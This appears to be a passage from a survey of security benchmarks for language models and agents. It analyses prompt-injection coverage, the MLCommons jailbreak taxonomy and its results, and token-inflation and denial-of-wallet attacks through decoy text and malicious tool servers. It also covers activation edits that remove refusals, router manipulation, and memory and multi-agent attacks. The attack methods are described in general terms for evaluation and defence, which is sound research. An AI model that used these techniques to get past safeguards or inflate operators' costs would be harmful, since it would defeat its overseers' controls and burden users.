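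A collection of benchmarks can include hidden attacks and conditional attacks without including any attack that is both. Chang and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of distinctions as well. Visibility and condition, for example, allow four combinations: visible and unconditional, visible and conditional, hidden and unconditional, and hidden and conditional. Nine distinctions form 36 pairs, so the total is

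$$\binom{9}{2}\times 2^2 = 36\times 4 = 144$$

Together, the nine benchmarks leave 19 of the 144 combinations untested (13.2%). In each of the 36 pairs, one combination joins two less common forms. Of these 36 combinations, 15 are untested (41.7%), compared with four of the other 108 (3.7%). "Less common" is a loose label in one respect, since many attackers intend the user's task to succeed.

The missing combinations are possible to build. Picking one form from each of the nine distinctions gives 512 combinations, and Chang and colleagues wrote an example of each for an imaginary email assistant. These examples are illustrations that the researchers didn't run against an agent.

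A benchmark could cover all 144 pairs, and so score 100% on this measure, with only six of the 512 full configurations. Six suitably chosen attacks are enough to include every pairwise combination of nine two-way properties.

The 13.2% also describes an unusually varied collection, because Chang and colleagues chose the nine benchmarks for their diversity. A team that relies on one general benchmark would leave far more untested. Suppose that every attack in a benchmark is visible, in one piece, readable, unconditional and without lasting effect, and that the attacks vary freely in the other four respects. The five fixed distinctions form ten pairs with one combination each. Another 20 pairs join a fixed distinction to a free one and have two combinations each, and the four free distinctions form six pairs with all four:

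$$10\times 1 + 20\times 2 + 6\times 4 = 74$$

This benchmark would miss 70 of the 144 combinations, or 49%. But the nine benchmarks aren't the only ones for injection, so others may already test some of the 19 gaps.

The count also depends on how strictly the researchers separated on-topic from off-topic attacks. In one AgentDojo case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the planted text is an instruction to make a transfer to the attacker that reveals which music service the user subscribes to. The reference label is off-topic because the two payments have different purposes, but a language model labelled the attack on-topic. The same rule makes booking a flight off-topic for a user who wants a hotel. Since one case is enough to fill a combination, a looser rule could change the figure of 19.

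Cost is no obstacle to publishing such labels, since GPT-5.6-Luna, a low-priced OpenAI model, labelled 1,049 cases for an estimated $0.91. Labelling topic and intended effect still requires clear rules for each application, because the right label depends on what counts as part of the user's request.

### Cheap gaps and expensive gaps

Encoding is the easiest gap to fill because a program can convert an existing attack into Base64 without changing the user's task, the attacker's goal or the test for success. This is why Chang and colleagues treat readability as a special case in their pairwise analysis.

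Testing memory attacks takes more work, because the agent needs a memory that lasts between sessions and the benchmark has to run a later session to check whether the harm occurs there. Testing an attack split into several pieces requires several places where the attacker can plant text, and the agent has to visit them during one task. Testing trusted sources requires a policy on which sources the agent trusts.

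Work by Chang and colleagues suggests that some conditions are easy to add to test cases, although they also describe conditions as hard to add. They had a language model rewrite 40 AgentDojo cases so that each attack depended on a condition, and they didn't have to change the simulated workspace. New wording is enough if the user's current request can satisfy the condition. A condition that waits for a later session is hard to add because it also needs memory.

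A benchmark designer can therefore raise a coverage figure quickly by adding encoded copies of old attacks, without testing any of the harder properties. The nine distinctions are also incomplete. Chang and colleagues mention two more that would matter for some agents: whether the instruction arrives as text, image or sound, and whether it spreads from one agent to another.

### Seventeen mechanisms for jailbreaks

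MLCommons, a consortium that develops benchmarks for AI systems, has done comparable work on jailbreaks, publishing first a classification of attacks (version 0.7) and then a full benchmark (version 1.0). In the version 0.7 paper, *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) object that many earlier benchmarks had no stated principle for choosing attacks, which made it impossible to check what the benchmarks covered.

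Their taxonomy has four families, eight categories and 17 mechanisms:

| Family | Its two categories | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Edits to a single prompt; edits that work across many prompts | Misspelling a sensitive word so that a filter doesn't recognise it |
| Encoding abuse | Encoding and Unicode tricks; wrappers and schemas | Putting the request inside a rigid data format |
| Overt carriers | Direct overrides; role-play and templates | Giving the model a persona without restrictions |
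| Composition and ordering | Harmless framing; assembly from fragments | Splitting a request into parts that look innocent |

The categories divide into mechanisms. Perturbation, for example, has four: small changes to characters, local rewording, automatically discovered strings that work on many requests, and paraphrases that transfer between models. GCG's suffixes fit the description of the third mechanism, but Iyer and colleagues classify them as obfuscation.

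Three rules determine where a prompt belongs. Prompts are classified by how they work, regardless of the harm they aim at. Each branch of the taxonomy divides by a single criterion, and each prompt goes only under its dominant mechanism. Without the last rule, a role-play prompt with a few altered letters could count under both role-play and perturbation, and the benchmark would seem to cover more than it does. However, Maple and colleagues exclude prompts that mix several techniques without a clear dominant one, even though attackers have no reason to avoid such mixtures.

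The researchers drew on academic papers, technical reports and public lists of attacks from 2015 to 2025. Version 1.0 of the taxonomy gives each mechanism a prevalence value, which is its relative representation in these sources, so it doesn't measure how often attackers use the mechanism or how well it works. Publicity can also influence the selection, because an attack can enter through a separate route if it gets substantial press coverage or spreads quickly among practitioners. The researchers document those sources separately.

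Maple and colleagues claim that well-known styles such as role-play templates and invented personas dominate informal collections of attacks, while less visible mechanisms get too little attention. They support this by citing surveys. A table in Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of jailbreak research, allows a partial check. It sorts 34 representative attack methods into seven types:

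| Type of attack | Methods |
|---|---|
| Search guided by gradients, output probabilities or similar signals | 9 |
| Strategies designed by people, including role-play | 8 |
| Prompts written or refined by another language model | 6 |
| Conversations over several turns | 5 |
| Specific weaknesses, such as ciphers or less common languages | 3 |
| Small edits or reordering of the text | 2 |
| Mutations of ready-made templates | 1 |

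The first three types account for 23 of the 34 methods, or 68%. Ciphers and small edits are rare, as Maple and colleagues suggest, but the largest group is automated search, and only one method mutates ready-made templates. The mismatch may arise because Xu and colleagues list methods from research papers, while Maple and colleagues describe informal collections. Researchers also tend to publish new methods rather than write another paper about a popular template.

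### The first full run of the MLCommons benchmark

For version 1.0, Maple and colleagues used 264 harmful requests, 24 for each hazard, in plain and disguised form. All eight models they tested have weights that anyone can download. They implemented twelve attacks but left one out of the analysis because of a limitation in the automated judge.

Their main measure is the Resilience Gap, which expresses the rise in unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65% as a fall in the share of non-violating responses (NVR):

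$$\mathrm{RG} = \mathrm{NVR}_{\text{baseline}} - \mathrm{NVR}_{\text{attack}} = 88.92\% - 81.35\% = 7.57 \text{ points}$$

The three smallest models, however, had a mean gap of about 21 points. Since the mean gap across all eight models is 7.57 points, the other five must average slightly below zero, so the whole increase comes from the three smallest.

Maple and colleagues call the difference by size preliminary, with good reason. They used one of the three small models, Qwen 2.5 7B, to help choose the strongest version of each attack, and one attack also used it to write prompts. They disclose this overlap and warn that Qwen's gap may be too high. The difference also depends on where they divided the size classes. They set the boundary at 31 billion parameters and put Gemma 4 31B in the larger class. Gemma had a negative gap, so moving it into the smaller class would reduce that class's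 mean from about 21 points to below 16.

The plain requests weren't a random sample either. The researchers tried a large pool of requests on twelve models, kept those that at least two models had answered unsafely, and then favoured requests that most models had handled safely. The baseline of 11.08% therefore doesn't estimate how often models comply with harmful requests in general.

The baseline for a single hazard can depend on very few unsafe answers. Each hazard has 24 requests and eight models, which gives 192 plain responses, so the 1.56% baseline for violent crimes represents three unsafe answers. The rate for violent crimes rose to 16.67% under attack, and this increase of 15.11 points was the largest of any hazard. Sexual content had the highest baseline, 20.31%, and was the only hazard whose rate fell under attack, to 17.67%.

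An earlier MLCommons release, version 0.5, reported a gap of 19.8 points for text models. The later release reported 7.57, but the two used different models, requests, attacks and judges. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the drop as direct evidence that models have become safer.

### Differences between attacks, and the judge's errors

Role-play and templates produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and wrappers and schemas did so 32.8% of the time. Encoding and Unicode tricks, direct overrides and both kinds of perturbation succeeded only 12.0% to 14.9% of the time. Maple and colleagues suggest that attacks work better when they give a request a legitimate-looking frame or a fixed output format than when they alter its surface form.

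These results complicate the concern that benchmarks over-represent familiar styles. If role-play really is the most effective category, a benchmark with too much of it would make models look worse than a balanced one would. The low success rate for encoding is also ambiguous because some models may have failed to decode the requests. In that case, a more capable model might be easier to attack this way.

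Eleven attacks in seven categories average fewer than two per category, so each category's result depends heavily on which attacks the researchers happened to implement. Even similar attacks can score very differently. In JailbreakBench, two suffix searches scored 3% and 90% against Llama-2.

The automated judge also makes errors. When Maple and colleagues compared it with human labels, it had marked 16.4% of the unsafe responses as safe and 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. They accepted many false alarms to miss fewer unsafe responses.

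But these error rates can't have applied to the benchmark run. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe responses and 83.6% of unsafe ones would flag at least 37.9% of any set of responses. The reported unsafe rate under attack was 18.65% overall and 35.7% in the most effective category. The human-labelled responses may have been harder to judge than those in the full run, which would make the judge look worse than it was. In any case, the published error rates can't be used to correct the published results.

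The human labels also have weaknesses. They cover 859 responses to only 15 requests. Nine people labelled the same 40 responses and mostly agreed on whether each was unsafe, with a reliability score of 0.88, but only one person labelled the remaining 819. The set also has no examples of two attacks added to the benchmark later.

The comparison between categories is reliable only if the judge makes similar errors in each. Maple and colleagues say that judges and people find narrative or unusually formatted responses harder to assess, and role-play and wrapper attacks are likely to produce such responses. Judge error could therefore explain part of the roughly 20-point gap between these two categories and the others. Maple and colleagues argue that the judge was stable enough for relative grades, but they accept that its errors may not cancel out across attacks.

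### What the benchmark leaves out

Maple and colleagues list the exclusions of version 1.0 explicitly:

- attacks over several turns
- images and other media
- agents and tools
- extraction of a system's hidden instructions
- poisoned data and other attacks on training
- changes to a model's weights
- attacks that need access to a model's internal states

The taxonomy also leaves out multilingual attacks and indirect prompt injection. Closed commercial models were not tested either, partly because their terms of service may forbid adversarial testing and partly because MLCommons wants control over who keeps its prompts. The results therefore don't cover many of the most widely used chatbots.

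MLCommons keeps the attacks secret so that developers can't train their models to resist those particular prompts. As a result, outsiders can't see which of the 17 mechanisms the benchmark tests. But each attack belongs to one mechanism, so the eleven attacks in the analysis can cover at most 11 of the 17, or 65%.

The same analysis covers seven of eight categories, or 88%. Eleven attacks would match at most 11 of the 377 safety-bypass categories, or 3%, on the map by Iyer and colleagues, where each method corresponds to one category. The comparison is harsh because that map includes images and other attacks that MLCommons deliberately excludes. Still, reporting only the 88% would give readers a very different impression.

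### Success rate as the only measure

Jailbreak studies are often narrow in how they measure attacks as well as in which attacks they use. Xu and colleagues compared 28 benchmarks, surveys and other frameworks for evaluating jailbreaks. They write that 20 of the 28 measure attacks by ASR alone, but their table shows 18, including nine of the 14 works it classes as benchmarks. Some of these works also measure things other than the attack, such as how much a defence harms normal performance.

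The table records seven works that measure an attack's cost in time or computation and three that measure whether it transfers from one model to another. None measures what Xu and colleagues call stability. They calculate this by repeating the attack on each harmful request, working out a separate ASR for each request, and taking the standard deviation of those rates:

$$\beta = \operatorname{std}(\alpha_1,\ldots,\alpha_K)$$

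Here $\alpha_1$ is the success rate on the first request, and $K$ is the number of requests. A lower $\beta$ means the attack works about equally well on all requests.

Two attacks can have the same ASR of 50% but different values of $\beta$. If one always succeeds on half the requests and never succeeds on the rest, its $\beta$ is 0.5. If the other has a 50% chance of success on every request, its $\beta$ is 0. With ten attempts per request, the first attack still fails on half the requests, while the second succeeds at least once on 99.9% of them if the attempts are independent. A benchmark that reports only the ASR can't distinguish between these attacks, though the second is far more dangerous to a service that allows unlimited retries.

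Xu and colleagues also warn that a defence can score well by making a model give safe but useless answers, so their framework includes performance on ordinary tasks and the extra time and computation a defence requires. The framework would make jailbreak tests more informative, but it covers only attacks that try to get harmful text out of a model.

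## Specialist benchmarks and attack papers for the classes left out

Iyer and colleagues found no test of service disruption or model internals in the six benchmarks they audited. Specialist benchmarks cover parts of both classes, but there is little sign yet that anyone besides their creators uses the ones for service disruption.

### Long reasoning, slow service and blocked answers

An LLM does a round of computation for every token it generates, a token being a word or part of a word. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, a survey of attacks on computing resources, write the cost of an answer of $T$ tokens as

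$$C(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t$$

where $c_t$ is the cost of the $t$-th token. This cost can itself rise as the answer grows, because the model has to take account of more text at each step. Longer output therefore means more work for the provider's hardware, and a higher bill for customers who pay by the token.

The survey separates two ways of lengthening output. In "overthinking", the model stays on the task and stops by itself, but only after far more reasoning than the task needs. In "unbounded drift", it falls into a loop and may continue until the system cuts it off. Drift is more destructive, but anyone who reads the output will probably notice it. Overthinking can still end in a normal answer, so a judge that checks for harmful content would find nothing wrong.

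In OverThink, one of the quieter attacks, the attacker plants decoy reasoning problems in text that the model will retrieve while answering someone else's question. The model works through the decoys in its intermediate reasoning, then gives the user a correct answer. Iyer and colleagues report that this multiplied reasoning tokens by up to 46. At that maximum, a question that normally takes 500 reasoning tokens would take 23,000. The survey lists a price of $15 per million output tokens for GPT-5.4, so the reasoning would cost about 35 cents instead of less than one cent.

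The attacker in OverThink controls a web page or document, and the victim is whoever pays for the answer. In ThinkTrap, the attacker is a customer who sends the provider prompts that take a lot of computation to answer. The attack uses only the model's replies to search for inputs that produce very long output. Iyer and colleagues report that it increased response times by a factor of 100 and cut throughput, the amount of work the system completes in a given time, to 1% of capacity with five requests a minute.

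*Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that ThinkTrap produced long outputs from commercial services, but its researchers measured the loss of throughput separately, on a system they hosted themselves. A large provider with more hardware and limits on each customer might lose much less. The result shows that a few requests can saturate a particular server, not that five requests a minute would disable a commercial chatbot.

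CatAttack makes reasoning models less accurate as well as making them use more tokens. It adds one of three fixed, irrelevant pieces of text to a question. The same three worked on several models, including DeepSeek R1, o1 and o3-mini, without any adjustment. Iyer and colleagues report that the error rate tripled and that the models used more than 1.5 times the token budget on 42% of questions. A tripled error rate could mean a rise from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%, so a benchmark would have to publish the starting rate too.

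An attacker can also use a safety filter to block legitimate answers. For example, a customer might ask a shopping assistant to compare two kettles, and text planted on one product page could trigger the filter and block the comparison. Iyer and colleagues include this kind of attack in their taxonomy but don't report a measured success rate for it.

Jailbreak benchmarks are particularly ill-suited to testing attacks that make a model refuse harmless requests, because their judges count a refusal as a success for the model. A filter that blocks everything gets a perfect score. JailbreakBench also includes harmless counterparts to its harmful requests, which can reveal a model that refuses too much in general, but they don't test whether an outsider can cause refusals on demand.

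### How a tool can run up an agent's bill

Operators can cap the length of a single answer, which limits OverThink and similar attacks. The cap is much less effective for agents, because one task can involve many calls to the model. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) exploit this weakness in *Beyond Max Tokens*. The attacker runs a tool server that the agent already uses. The server accepts the usual requests and eventually returns the right result, but first it leads the agent through a series of extra calls and has it write long, useless text in each one.

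The researchers tested the attack on six models with 464 queries, each of which needed only one tool. On one of the two query sets, Llama-3.3-70B normally wrote 260 tokens per query. Under attack it wrote 81,830, about five times the 16,384-token limit on a single reply. Mistral Large had the largest increase, from 87 tokens to 57,255, a factor of 658. The smallest increase was a factor of about 66.

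Zhou and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the agent makes the long chain of calls and also completes the user's task. By this rule, the attack succeeded on 96.2% of the queries for Llama-3.3-70B, which completed 98.1% with a benign server. A benchmark that checked only the final result would have found almost no difference between the two servers.

The factor of 658 is so large partly because the original tasks were short. An agent that already needed 20,000 tokens for a research task would have to write more than 13 million to reach the same factor. The tests also ran on a modified agent program in an isolated environment, so they don't show how often a commercial product would stop the chain.

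The attacker can also make the agent pay repeatedly for reading. Many agents keep earlier tool results in their working text so that they can refer back to them, and every new call to the model then includes the whole accumulated history. The *Persistent Billable State* team calls an attack on this mechanism "denial of wallet". If the first input has $P$ tokens and each tool result adds $R$, the total input over $N$ calls, ignoring other additions to the history, is

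$$N P+\frac{N(N-1)}{2}R$$

With a first input of 500 tokens and results of 800 tokens each, 10 calls use 41,000 input tokens and 20 calls use 162,000. Doubling the number of calls nearly quadruples the total. A harmless tool that returned results of the same size would cause the same growth, so the attacker contributes the padding and the pressure to make more calls.

The team's benchmark, DoW-Bench, has six versions of the attack. A malicious tool may return large results from the start, keep changing their form, or begin with small ones and enlarge them later. It may also send the agent to other tools, prompt it to write long output, or adjust its results to stay under a suspected limit. The researchers ran 243 sessions on six model families. In the most extreme one, the total input was 14,293 times that of the first call.

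This number looks far worse than 658 or 46, but the three have different denominators:

| Attack | Highest reported factor | What the factor compares |
|---|---|---|
| OverThink | 46 | Reasoning tokens with and without the attack |
| ThinkTrap | 100 | Response time with and without the attack |
| Zhou and colleagues | 658 | Output tokens per query with a malicious and an honest tool server |
| DoW-Bench | 14,293 | All input tokens in a session and those in its first call |

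DoW-Bench calculates its factor by dividing by the first call of the same session, which is bound to be small because each session starts from a trigger of 2 to 10 tokens plus whatever the system adds. A normal session of several calls also has a factor above 1. The dollar figures are easier to interpret. Among the sessions with a listed price, attacks cost 82 cents on average and $3.40 at most, while normal sessions cost 1.4 cents on average and 2.5 cents at most. The ratio of the averages is about 59. This comparison is still rough because it rests on only nine normal sessions and the two groups may not have had the same mix of models.

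DoW-Bench also shows how a narrow choice of attacks can mislead. A test with only the most direct attack would have made Llama-3.3-70B look fairly resistant, because all nine runs ended within two turns and total input averaged 22.6 times that of the first call. The version of the attack that starts small and grows later averaged 385.7 times.

None of this gives an estimate for the newest models. The only OpenAI models in the main DoW-Bench comparison are GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024. More capable agents might recognise a pointless chain of calls sooner or persist with it for longer.

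### What a full test of availability would measure

Each of the five measures that Iyer and colleagues propose for a service-disruption benchmark can miss an attack that another would catch:

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Token ratio | Tokens used under attack, divided by tokens used for the same task without it | Delays that don't come from extra tokens |
| Latency ratio | Response time under attack, divided by normal response time | Spending on work that the user doesn't have to wait for |
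| Cost | The price of the complete task, including every call to the model | The effect on other customers |
| Correctness | The share of tasks that the system completes correctly under attack | Correct answers at an excessive price |
| Throughput | The number of legitimate requests completed per minute during the attack | A large bill for a single victim |

The survey of resource attacks by Zhang and colleagues recommends a slightly different set of measures: output length and response time for the model, processor and memory use for the hardware, and throughput for the service. It leaves out correctness and cost. Without a measure of correctness, a defence that cuts off every long answer would look excellent. Iyer and colleagues leave out the hardware measures, which a customer of a commercial service usually can't obtain.

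Only two of the 17 entries for attacks on text and reasoning models in the survey's tables list throughput among their measures, and at least five list correctness or task success. The others mostly report output length, delay or energy, which makes it hard to tell how many customers a provider could still serve during an attack.

The ThinkTrap result is informative only because the paper reports the attacker's limit of five requests a minute. Reducing capacity to 1% would mean little if the attacker had needed as much hardware as the provider.

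There is also no obvious point at which an expensive answer becomes a successful attack. A jailbreak judge can mark each answer 0 or 1, but cost is a matter of degree. The CatAttack figure of 42% depends on a threshold of 1.5 times the budget. DoW-Bench uses a limit of 10 cents, which 51 of its 69 priced attack sessions exceeded; fewer would have exceeded a limit of one dollar. Publishing the whole distribution of costs would let readers apply their own limit.

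DoW-Bench ran one attack 11 times on Llama-3.3-70B, and a few extreme sessions dominated the result: the standard deviation of the amplification factor was about three times its mean. With results this spread out, the highest of 11 runs is a poor guide to what a typical user would pay, and one more run could change the average a lot.

A test of defences also has to include ordinary work. The same team tried several ways of handling old tool results on tasks that needed them. When they deleted the old results, the agent completed 2 of 12 tasks with each of two providers. Replacing the results with short summaries raised this to 10 of 12 with one provider and 11 of 12 with the other. Keeping all the old results raised the average cost by 21% to 36% in a related set of tasks.

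A fixed spending limit had a similar drawback. With a limit of 10 cents, an agent completed 13 of 24 long tasks. It completed 22 when the system released more money after checking that the agent had made progress. If a benchmark had measured only how well each method contained attacks, the fixed limit might have seemed good enough.

A defence can also use tokens, for example when it asks a model to check progress or restart a failed task. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) includes all of these calls in the total when testing its own defence. This is a sensible rule for a public benchmark, since operators pay for these calls too.

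### When a test becomes a standard benchmark

The survey counts two public benchmarks for excessive output. *BenchOverflow* (2026), by Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid, uses ordinary text prompts. *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (2025), by Guo and colleagues, tests how well an attacker who can see only the model's replies can cause overlong answers.

Both concern a user who sends text to a model, so they can show which models are prone to long answers. They cover part of one cell, service disruption by instructional techniques, in the map by Iyer and colleagues. Neither tests planted web text, a shared service under load or malicious tools. OverThink, the throughput part of ThinkTrap and the attack by Zhou and colleagues would need a different setup.

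Iyer and colleagues cite *BenchOverflow* but still say that attacks on availability lack any standardised evaluation. *BenchOverflow* has a fixed procedure and measures the same thing for every model, so it meets the usual definition of a benchmark. Their claim is easier to defend if a standard benchmark must also be used by many independent teams.

There is little evidence on whether other researchers use the two benchmarks. None of the attacks and defences in the survey's tables uses either one as its data set, but most of that work is older than both. Zhou and colleagues took their queries from ToolBench and BFCL, which test ordinary tool use, and DoW-Bench is a new system built for its own paper. Researchers studying agents had little reason to choose a benchmark of chat prompts.

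Zhang and colleagues describe the existing benchmarks as limited and fragmented, which seems fairer than calling the class untested. Chen and colleagues likewise write that resource exhaustion in agents remains "less explored" than other risks. Developers can start with existing material to test for overlong answers, but they have to design their own test to find out how many customers would lose service.

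Open-source scanning tools, which send a model a large collection of attacks and report the results, make the boundary even less clear. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman et al., 2024) compared four of them, Garak, Giskard, PyRIT and CyberSecEval, and found serious problems in how reliably they recognised successful attacks. Unlike a fixed list such as AdvBench, a scanner's collection can also change between releases, so two companies whose models "passed" the same scanner may have been tested against different attacks.

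### Attacks inside the model

A prompt passes through many layers of computation before a model produces any text. The weights are numbers fixed during training, and the activations are temporary values the model calculates for each prompt. The last step gives a probability for every possible next token. An attacker who can access the weights, activations or probabilities may be able to remove a refusal without finding a persuasive prompt.

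This mainly concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Customers of a closed service normally see only text, though some services also reveal output probabilities. A low ASR on prompts therefore reflects the access those customers have, but for an open-weight model it leaves out an easy attack available to anyone with the right hardware and skills.

Iyer and colleagues describe several attacks that act while the model is running. One adds a fixed pattern to the activations of Vicuna-7B, an older open-weight model, and reduces its refusal rate on AdvBench from 82% to 2%. Another separates recognizing a harmful request from refusing it, and has an attack success rate of 97.88% on AdvBench. Disabling both recognition and refusal at a single layer also succeeded 95% of the time on HarmBench.

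A third attack, VulMine, lowers the probability of words that begin a refusal. It succeeded on 96% of AdvBench behaviours, compared with 69% for GCG. Iyer and colleagues use this gap to argue that benchmarks miss a stronger attack. The gap is weak evidence unless both attacks were tested with the same model, judge and answer length, because GCG's success rate against one version of Llama-2 has ranged from 3% to 56%.

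All three attacks were scored on requests from existing benchmarks, which somewhat weakens the case that model internals need entirely new tests. If the attacker wants forbidden text, AdvBench and HarmBench already supply the goals and a way to judge the answers. They lack a set of attacks that act on the model's internals and a common rule on how much access and computing time the attacker gets.

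One attack in the same column needs no access to the internals. Some services use a router, a program that sends easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. Researchers found short texts that, when placed before a question, made open-source routers send 88% to 100% of queries to the expensive model. The figure was 79% to 91% on Unify, a commercial router, and costs rose by up to eight times on another service, OpenRouter. A text-only benchmark could test this if the operator recorded which model answered and what it cost.

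Attacks that change a model's weights through further training happen before the model receives the prompt, and their effects last. Iyer and colleagues leave these attacks off their map, but anyone who releases an open-weight model has an obvious reason to worry about them, because whoever downloads the model can retrain it.

Benchmarks for this kind of tampering exist. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che and colleagues (2025) used attacks on weights and activations, as well as ordinary prompts, to test methods for removing dangerous knowledge from models. *TamperBench* (2026) collects retraining attacks and attacks on internal activations in a common framework for open-weight models. These two projects show that Iyer and colleagues overstate the gap when they write that no current public benchmark provides the access needed to test model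 internals.

Coverage within this class is still uneven. Tampering benchmarks test whether someone can restore dangerous abilities or remove refusals, but not whether an attacker can steer an agent's choice of tools by changing its activations. Iyer and colleagues found no published attack of this kind. The attacker would need internal access to an agent that someone else is running, which would be unusual.

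### Tools, secrets, memory and other inputs

In some benchmarks, unlike InjecAgent and AgentDojo, the user attacks the agent directly. AgentHarm, which Chen and colleagues list among existing tests of agents, uses harmful requests that take several steps to carry out. Agent Security Bench includes attacks in the user's own prompt as well as in tool results. The second version of CyberSecEval, a set of security tests from Meta, tests whether a model will help a user attack the computer that runs its code. The wider literature therefore has tests for the direct tool hijacking cells that are empty on the map of the six benchmarks.

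These tests measure different kinds of failure. In AgentHarm, the user wants the harmful result, and the agent should refuse. An employee using a company's office assistant might ask for something harmless in itself that they have no right to see, such as a colleague's salary. A model could refuse every criminal request in AgentHarm and still reveal the salary. Testing for this failure requires a policy on what each user may do.

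*Raccoon* (2024), another specialist benchmark, tests whether users can get an application to reveal the hidden prompt its developer wrote, with and without defences. Only seven of the 35 types of information disclosure in the taxonomy by Iyer and colleagues concern such prompts, so a good score on Raccoon would leave most types of information disclosure untested. Of the others, eleven concern other sensitive data, nine concern probing a system for information about itself, six concern copying a model or its design, and two concern training data.

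The copyright requests in HarmBench are at best a partial test of training data extraction, because the researcher knows in advance which text to look for. An attacker seeking private records may not know this, and would need a way to tell real records from ones the model invented.

Agent Security Bench also includes memory poisoning attacks, and the prompt injection audit included two benchmarks devoted to memory. All of these mainly test whether a planted memory leads to a harmful action. Memory can also affect an agent's resource use, because stored text may return in later sessions. The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes this effect as largely unexplored.

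Attacks can also spread through the links between agents. In the CORBA attack, one agent passes a self-copying instruction to the next, so the group keeps exchanging messages without getting any work done. Testing one agent at a time can't show whether an instruction spreads, however many cases the test contains. *TAMAS* (2025) is a benchmark for attacks on multi-agent systems.

Image attacks have received much more attention than sound or video attacks. Besides HarmBench, benchmarks such as *MM-SafetyBench* (2023) test whether images can bypass a model's safety training. The third version of CyberSecEval adds prompt injections inside images. Like the text benchmarks, these tests measure harmful answers or disobedience and don't measure cost.

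Images can also make a model do extra computation. In an attack called Hidden Tail, a doctored picture makes the model generate a long run of tokens that the user never sees, so a judge that reads only the visible answer misses the attack. Iyer and colleagues mention altered video that increased output more than 200-fold, but the survey finds that the risks from sound and video remain largely unexamined.

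### Which classes remain untested

The table sorts the classes by the kind of test available. "Widely tested" means that researchers other than their creators regularly use the benchmarks. "Specialist" means that a dedicated public benchmark or published test system covers at least part of the class. "Attack papers only" means that neither the audit nor the survey lists a benchmark for the class, though an obscure or very recent one may exist.

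| Class | Status | Available tests | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety bypass through text | Widely tested | AdvBench, HarmBench, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT | Attacks adjusted to each defence |
| Tool hijacking through planted text | Widely tested | InjecAgent, AgentDojo | Hidden, split and delayed instructions |
| Safety bypass through images | Specialist, with some coverage in HarmBench | MM-SafetyBench | Sound and video |
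| Tool hijacking by the user | Specialist | AgentHarm, Agent Security Bench, CyberSecEval | Rules on what each user may do |
| Extraction of hidden prompts | Specialist | Raccoon | Other kinds of secret |
| Attacks on agent memory | Specialist | Agent Security Bench, Sleeper Memory, Trojan Hippo | Effects on cost |
| Attacks that spread between agents | Specialist | TAMAS | Effects on availability |
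| Retraining and changed activations | Specialist | TamperBench, the tests by Che and colleagues | Goals other than harmful output |
| Overlong answers to a user's prompt | Specialist | BenchOverflow, the tests by Guo and colleagues | Correctness and load on a shared service |
| Inflated tool bills for agents | Specialist | DoW-Bench | Independent use and newer models |
| Decoy problems in retrieved text | Attack papers only | None named | Reasoning costs when the answer is correct |
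| Loss of throughput for other users | Attack papers only | None named | A fixed attacker budget and server |
| Safety filters triggered to block honest users | Attack papers only | None named | Refusals that an outsider causes |
| Manipulated routing between models | Attack papers only | None named | A record of which model answered |

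## What a score can support when the attack sample is uneven

The success rate for a whole benchmark is an average over the kinds of attack it contains. Anyone who cites that average as evidence about a product assumes that the product will face a similar mixture of attacks, or that the mixture doesn't matter. Suppose class $i$ of attacks succeeds against a model at rate $p_i$. If the class makes up a share $b_i$ of the benchmark and a share $w_i$ of the attacks in deployment, the benchmark's error is

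$$\sum_i b_i p_i-\sum_i w_i p_i=\sum_i (b_i-w_i)\,p_i$$

Here are some invented numbers for a company's assistant:

| Class of attack | Success rate | Share of benchmark | Share of deployed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised requests | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Planted instructions | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Attacks on running costs | 60% | 0% | 30% |

The benchmark average is 13%, but attackers succeed 28% of the time. The missing class lowers the benchmark's figure by 18 points and the surplus of disguised requests raises it by 3, for a net error of 15 points. If all three classes succeeded at the same rate, the two averages would match, because the shares in each column add up to 100%. In the MLCommons run, however, the most effective category worked about three times as often as the least effective.

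Each $p_i$ also depends on more than the model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an ASR as an estimate of a probability. That probability is undefined until someone specifies a threat model and what counts as success.

### Bounds when some attacks go untested

Developers rarely know the success rate of attacks they haven't tested, but they can still work out limits. Let $u$ be the share of deployed attacks that belong to untested classes, and $m$ the success rate of the rest, in the proportions in which they occur. At one extreme every untested attack fails, and at the other every one succeeds, so

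$$(1-u)m \;\le\; \text{overall success rate} \;\le\; (1-u)m+u$$

With $m=2\%$ and $u=30\%$, the overall rate lies between 1.4% and 31.4%. This range is always $u$ wide, so even a perfect score on the tested classes would leave a range of 0% to 30%.

The upper end is deliberately pessimistic, and a modest extra fact would lower it a lot. If someone could establish that the untested attacks succeed at most twice as often as the tested ones, the overall rate would be at most $0.7\times 2\%+0.3\times 4\%=2.6\%$. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper from the security company APIsec, calls for a "linking assumption" between test and deployment. Without one, a test with no harmful answers puts no upper limit on harm in deployment, because the harmful cases may all lie where the test has hardly any prompts.

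Kaur also compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. By two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This doesn't estimate $u$, because the real queries came from ordinary use, and an attack benchmark ought to differ from ordinary use. Kaur acknowledges this and knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic that could settle the matter.

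### Average against worst case

The deployed average is the right figure if attackers choose methods without considering which ones work. An attacker who tries several methods and keeps the best succeeds at the rate of the class the model defends against least well, $\max_i p_i$. In the invented example, that rate is 60% rather than 28%, and halving the success rate of disguised requests wouldn't change it. The shares $w_i$ may also shift in response to a defence, since attackers have a reason to abandon methods the developer has just defended against.

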